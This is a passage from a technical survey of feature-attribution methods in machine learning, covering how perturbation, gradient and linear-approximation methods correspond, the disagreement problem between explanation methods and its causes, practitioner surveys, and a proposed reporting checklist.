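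### Features, training data and components

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues at Harvard proposed that attribution to input features, training examples and model components uses three shared techniques: perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. Their table of methods includes these counterparts:

| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb one at a time | occlusion | leave one out and retrain | activation patching |
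| Shapley value | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| First-order gradient | Gradient × Input | GradDot | attribution patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | datamodels | COAR |

GradDot takes the dot product of the gradient for a training example and the gradient for a test example. COAR scores components so that the sum of several components' scores predicts the effect of removing them together.

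Three cells of the original table are empty: learned masks for training data, game-theoretic values other than the Shapley value for components, and second-order gradients for components. The Harvard group suggested using second derivatives for components, and the correction in *When Attribution Patching Lies* fits that last cell.

A method that arguably belongs in the game-theoretic cell existed before the table appeared. In 2024, Kramár and colleagues tested several alternatives, including one that patches random sets of components, with each component included with probability p. A component's score is the average effect of the sets that contain it minus the average effect of the sets that don't. On a single pair of prompts, the expected score at p = 1/2 is the Banzhaf value. In the running example, the expected scores are 4 − 4p and 5 − 4p, which approach the occlusion scores as p approaches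 0. Kramár and colleagues derive the same kind of bias, proportional to p, for a simple model of interactions.

The table groups Integrated Gradients, TracIn and attribution path patching as methods that trace a path, but they have little in common beyond that label. Integrated Gradients follows a line of intermediate inputs, TracIn follows the model's parameters through training, and path patching follows connections between components. EAP-IG would be a closer match for Integrated Gradients.

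Theorems about input attribution also apply to a model's components, because the output is a function of an activation in the same sense that it is a function of an input. Experiments can test the predictions that follow from these theorems. For example, integrating one head's gradient must recover the effect of patching that head. This prediction failed on the IOI task in Pythia, which points to a problem in the experiment that would not be apparent from the error figures alone.

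The link between gradients and perturbation is looser for training data than for model components. Influence functions use a Taylor expansion to estimate the effect of leaving out a training example, but the derivation assumes that the training problem is convex, which is not true of neural networks. Even for components, the shared form does not predict how large the errors will be, so measuring them requires real patches. In Zhang and Wang's tests, the error of attribution patching ranged from 7 per cent for Gemma-2-2B on comparing numbers to 69 per cent for Pythia-410M on factual completion.

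## Disagreement between methods as practitioners meet it

Data scientists who run several attribution methods on the same prediction often get conflicting scores. Krishna, Han and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed practitioners, measured disagreement between six methods, and studied how people choose between conflicting explanations.

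### What counts as disagreement

Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 84 per cent said they regularly met conflicting explanations. Some conflicts concerned which features came out on top, in what order, or with what sign. Others concerned the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, for which 1 means perfect agreement:

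- Feature agreement is the share of the top k features, by absolute score, that two explanations have in common.
- Rank agreement counts only common features in the same position.
- Sign agreement counts only common features with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.
- Rank correlation compares the order of a chosen set of features.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

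How much two methods agree depends heavily on the measure used. In the running example, x₂ + x₁²·x₂ at (2, 1) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (8/3, 7/3) and the Shapley value gives (2, 3). With k = 2, their feature agreement and sign agreement are both 1, but their rank agreement is 0 and their rank correlation is −1.

The measures also have different chance levels. With seven features and k = 5, two random rankings have an average feature agreement of 0.71, and no two rankings can score below 0.6. The average rank agreement of two random rankings is only 0.14. Krishna and colleagues nevertheless use the same threshold for all the agreement measures, calling disagreement non-trivial when the score is below 0.75. For rank correlation, they use a threshold of 0.5.

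### Measured disagreement

They compared signed saliency, SmoothGrad, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network and two kinds of tree ensemble on each of two tabular data sets: COMPAS, with seven features of criminal defendants, and German Credit, with 20 features of borrowers. They used the gradient methods only on the logistic regression and the neural network. They also explained the predictions of an LSTM that sorted news articles by topic and a ResNet-18 image classifier.

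For the COMPAS neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. Saliency and SmoothGrad agreed strongly, as did Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed with those in the other.

Disagreement was worse on text. Among the top 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods averaged 0.273, and KernelSHAP's averaged 0.113.

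For images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored regions, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored pixels. The high correlation is less impressive than it looks because the regions came from hand-drawn outlines of objects, and a photograph usually has only a few of these. With four regions there are only 16 possible masks, so the 100 samples that each method used would cover nearly all of them.

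Sarpong and Commey cite the study by Krishna and colleagues for a median rank correlation below 0.5 across methods and tasks, but that study contains no such overall median. A single figure would also hide the contrast between pairs of methods that agree strongly and pairs that hardly agree.

### How people chose between explanations

The user study had 25 participants, 13 from academia and 12 from industry, and about half had also taken part in the interviews. Each saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network's predictions, and in 68 per cent of cases they judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Because Krishna and colleagues selected the examples, this figure does not estimate how often methods conflict in everyday work. They write in the main text that they selected for high disagreement, but in an appendix that they picked the defendant with the highest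 rank correlation for each pair.

The judgements followed the same pattern as the measurements. Everyone who compared saliency with SmoothGrad saw at least some agreement, while everyone who compared it with Integrated Gradients saw at least some disagreement.

When participants saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7 per cent of the times it was on offer and Gradient × Input 7 per cent. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

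- 33 per cent cited the method's theory, stability or publication date.
- 32 per cent preferred the explanation that better matched their intuition.
- 23 per cent said that LIME and SHAP were better for tabular data.

Participants answered "it depends" in 38 per cent of cases. One said the choice depended on whether they wanted a comparison with a baseline individual or a description of the model's local behaviour. This distinction between contribution and sensitivity resolves many of these conflicts.

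The study's instructions made this distinction hard to see because they described a high positive score as a large contribution by the feature to the prediction. That description is wrong for saliency and SmoothGrad, which measure the effect of small changes. A participant who believed it would have mistaken a difference in units for a disagreement about the same quantity.

Krishna and colleagues also asked participants about disagreements in their own work, and 14 of the 19 who answered had noticed them. Seven of those 14 resolved them by personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or one with a well-documented package. Five had no clear way to resolve them, and two proposed using a metric such as fidelity. A metric may not settle the disagreement, since *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* describes conflicts between the metrics themselves.

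### Later surveys

Recent surveys suggest that convenience still guides the choice of method. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts from industry and academia. Eight had used SHAP-based methods, seven had used LIME and six had used gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients. Some experts compared explanations from SHAP or LIME with those from other methods.

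Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Feature attribution was the most popular kind of explanation, but its 24 mentions were spread over 16 methods. Respondents could give several reasons for choosing a method, and 52.9 per cent cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47.1 per cent popularity and 29.4 per cent rigorous research. About a quarter did not know how to set the method's parameters, and 44.1 per cent did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

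Even so, 76.5 per cent of respondents found the explanations moderately or significantly helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misread. Their survey supports the findings of Krishna and colleagues about how practitioners choose between methods, but it does not replicate the 84 per cent figure because it did not measure how often methods disagree.

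### Sources of disagreement

The running example can produce four common kinds of conflict without any mistake in the formulas.

| Source | Conflicting scores | After matching the settings |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | saliency (4, 5); Gradient × Input (8, 5) | identical if both multiply by the input |
| Baseline | Integrated Gradients from (0, 0): (8/3, 7/3); from (1, 0): (5/3, 10/3) | identical if both use the same baseline |
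| Joint effects | Integrated Gradients (8/3, 7/3); Shapley value (2, 3) | still different |
| Sampling error | Shapley estimates from one random order each: (0, 5) and (4, 1) | both approach (2, 3) with more orders |

The clearest pattern in the results for tables is a split between two pairs of methods, which scale explains. Gradient × Input multiplies by the feature's value and Integrated Gradients by its distance from the baseline, while saliency and SmoothGrad do neither. In a logistic regression, the gradient is the list of coefficients times a positive number shared by all features, whether the output is a probability or log-odds. Saliency and SmoothGrad therefore rank features by coefficient, and the other two, with a zero baseline, rank them by coefficient times value. Krishna and colleagues found this split on the COMPAS data for both the logistic regression and the neural network,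 and scale alone accounts for it in the logistic regression. The split did not appear on photographs, where every pair of gradient methods disagreed strongly at the level of pixels.

Disagreement was similar or stronger on the neural networks. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to explain, so different methods may produce different false explanations. Correct scores can also diverge more on a complex model, because it can have more curvature and larger joint effects. Every score in the first three rows of the table is exact.

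Different baselines can reverse a ranking even in a linear model. The investor from the first section put in 100,000 and 1,000 dollars, and the two investments contribute 105,000 and 10,000 dollars from a baseline of zero. Suppose the baseline is instead the average client, who put in 99,000 and 500 dollars. The contributions are then 1,050 and 5,000 dollars, so the second investment ranks first. An analyst who runs Integrated Gradients from zero and SHAP from the average could easily blame the methods for this reversal, although both would return the same scores from the same baseline.

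The removal rule has a similar effect when features are correlated. *GRANITE* (2026), which looks for regions of the data where explanations agree, gives an example in which a feature enters the model linearly but its score depends on the rule. Using the same rule across methods removes this conflict, but the choice of rule also determines whether the explanation describes only the model's calculation or also how the features are related to each other.

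*GRANITE* defines disagreement more narrowly than Krishna and colleagues do, so that two explanations of the same behaviour disagree only if they differ in the removal rule or in the treatment of interactions. This excludes sampling error, which is sensible because more computation can reduce it.

Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing significantly, so sampling error probably had little effect on their measurements. It can matter more in everyday use, where people may keep the default settings. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured how much LIME's scores vary when only the random seed changes. If two methods differ by no more than this variation, the difference is not evidence that they disagree. The paper also discusses earlier findings that grouping ages into bins can shift SHAP scores even when the trained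 classifier stays the same, so methods being compared also need to use the same feature encoding.

When two methods use the same output, features, baseline and removal rule, and both are computed exactly, their attributions can differ only in how they handle joint effects. The size of this difference depends on the model, and it is zero in a linear model.

Krishna and colleagues studied how common disagreement is and left its causes to later work, so their figures do not show how much each cause contributes. On the tabular data, the split between the two pairs of gradient methods suggests that scale causes much of the disagreement among those four. The low agreement among LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient methods on text is harder to trace to one cause, because those methods differ in several settings at once.

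### Can disagreement reveal anything about the model?

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods reflects the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution, and that otherwise it reflects those choices. This is a fair warning against comparing saliency with KernelSHAP and concluding that the model is unstable, but it goes too far. Two methods that shared every choice and computed their scores exactly would usually have no disagreement to interpret.

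When two methods differ in one known choice, disagreement between them can be informative about the model. Integrated Gradients and the baseline version of the Shapley value, computed exactly from the same baseline, always agree on a model that is the sum of a multilinear function and functions of single features. If their scores differ, the model must contain a joint effect that is not multilinear. *XALIGN* (2026) presents a visual tool for comparing explanations and also treats disagreement as a source of insight into a model's behaviour. This works only if the analyst knows which settings differ.

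The procedure Sarpong and Commey propose for investigating a conflict is more useful than their general principle. An analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as words or pixels. The analyst then compares value functions and baselines, and measures each method's numerical error against a run with a larger budget. If a conflict remains, the analyst reports it as substantive. By this procedure, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value disagree substantively in the running example, even though they follow different paths.

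### The reporting checklist

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed that authors state five choices behind an attribution: the value function, the reference (the baseline or a distribution of baselines), the path, the perturbation distribution, and the conservation rule, which specifies what quantity a method such as LRP passes back through the layers of a network.

Their full checklist has ten items. The first three cover the model and output, the units and display of the scores, and the reference. The next four cover the value function or perturbation distribution, the path or sampling design, the axioms the method satisfies, and the numerical error. The last three are evidence: a test with randomised weights or labels, measures of faithfulness and stability, and a list of known failure modes. The conservation rule has no item of its own, which is odd for LRP users because LRP scores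 depend on it.

The five choices for two results on the running example are short enough to fit in a table:

| Choice | Occlusion: (4, 5) | Integrated Gradients: (8/3, 7/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | absent feature at 0, the other at its input value | none needed, since both features move together |
| Reference | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Path | a separate segment for each feature, ending at (2, 1) | straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) |
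| Perturbation distribution | the inputs (0, 1) and (2, 0), once each | points spread evenly along the line |
| Conservation rule | does not apply | does not apply |

Both results explain the same output relative to the same baseline, and both are exact, so the conflict must come from the inputs at which each method evaluates the model. If a chart were labelled only "occlusion" or "Integrated Gradients", a reader could not rule out a difference in baseline.

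Sarpong and Commey give an example for a real image classifier, with a blurred photograph as the reference, a straight path with 200 steps, and an integration error below 1 per cent. Those details would let another researcher repeat the calculation, but they do not explain why a blurred photograph is the right comparison for the user's question. A statement of purpose would help explain that choice more than a longer list of axioms would.

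### Effects on what users conclude

Sarpong and Commey support the checklist with arguments and filled-in examples but no experiment on readers. In a related study, *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), people judged whether 20 reviews were deceptive, with help from a model that was wrong about eight of them. Participants who also saw an explanation for the opposite conclusion trusted the model less and agreed with it less often than those who saw a single explanation. Extra information about a prediction can therefore change what people conclude, but an opposing argument is very different from a checklist of baselines and sample sizes.

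Technical details alone may not help most users. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1 per cent of respondents had difficulty explaining results to end users. Participants in the study by Krishna and colleagues had short descriptions of all six methods and links to the original papers, yet many still chose by reputation or intuition. Those descriptions did not specify the baselines, so the study does not show how people would have chosen if they had been shown the settings. A direct test would give two groups the same conflicting scores, list the settings for only one group, and compare their conclusions about the model.
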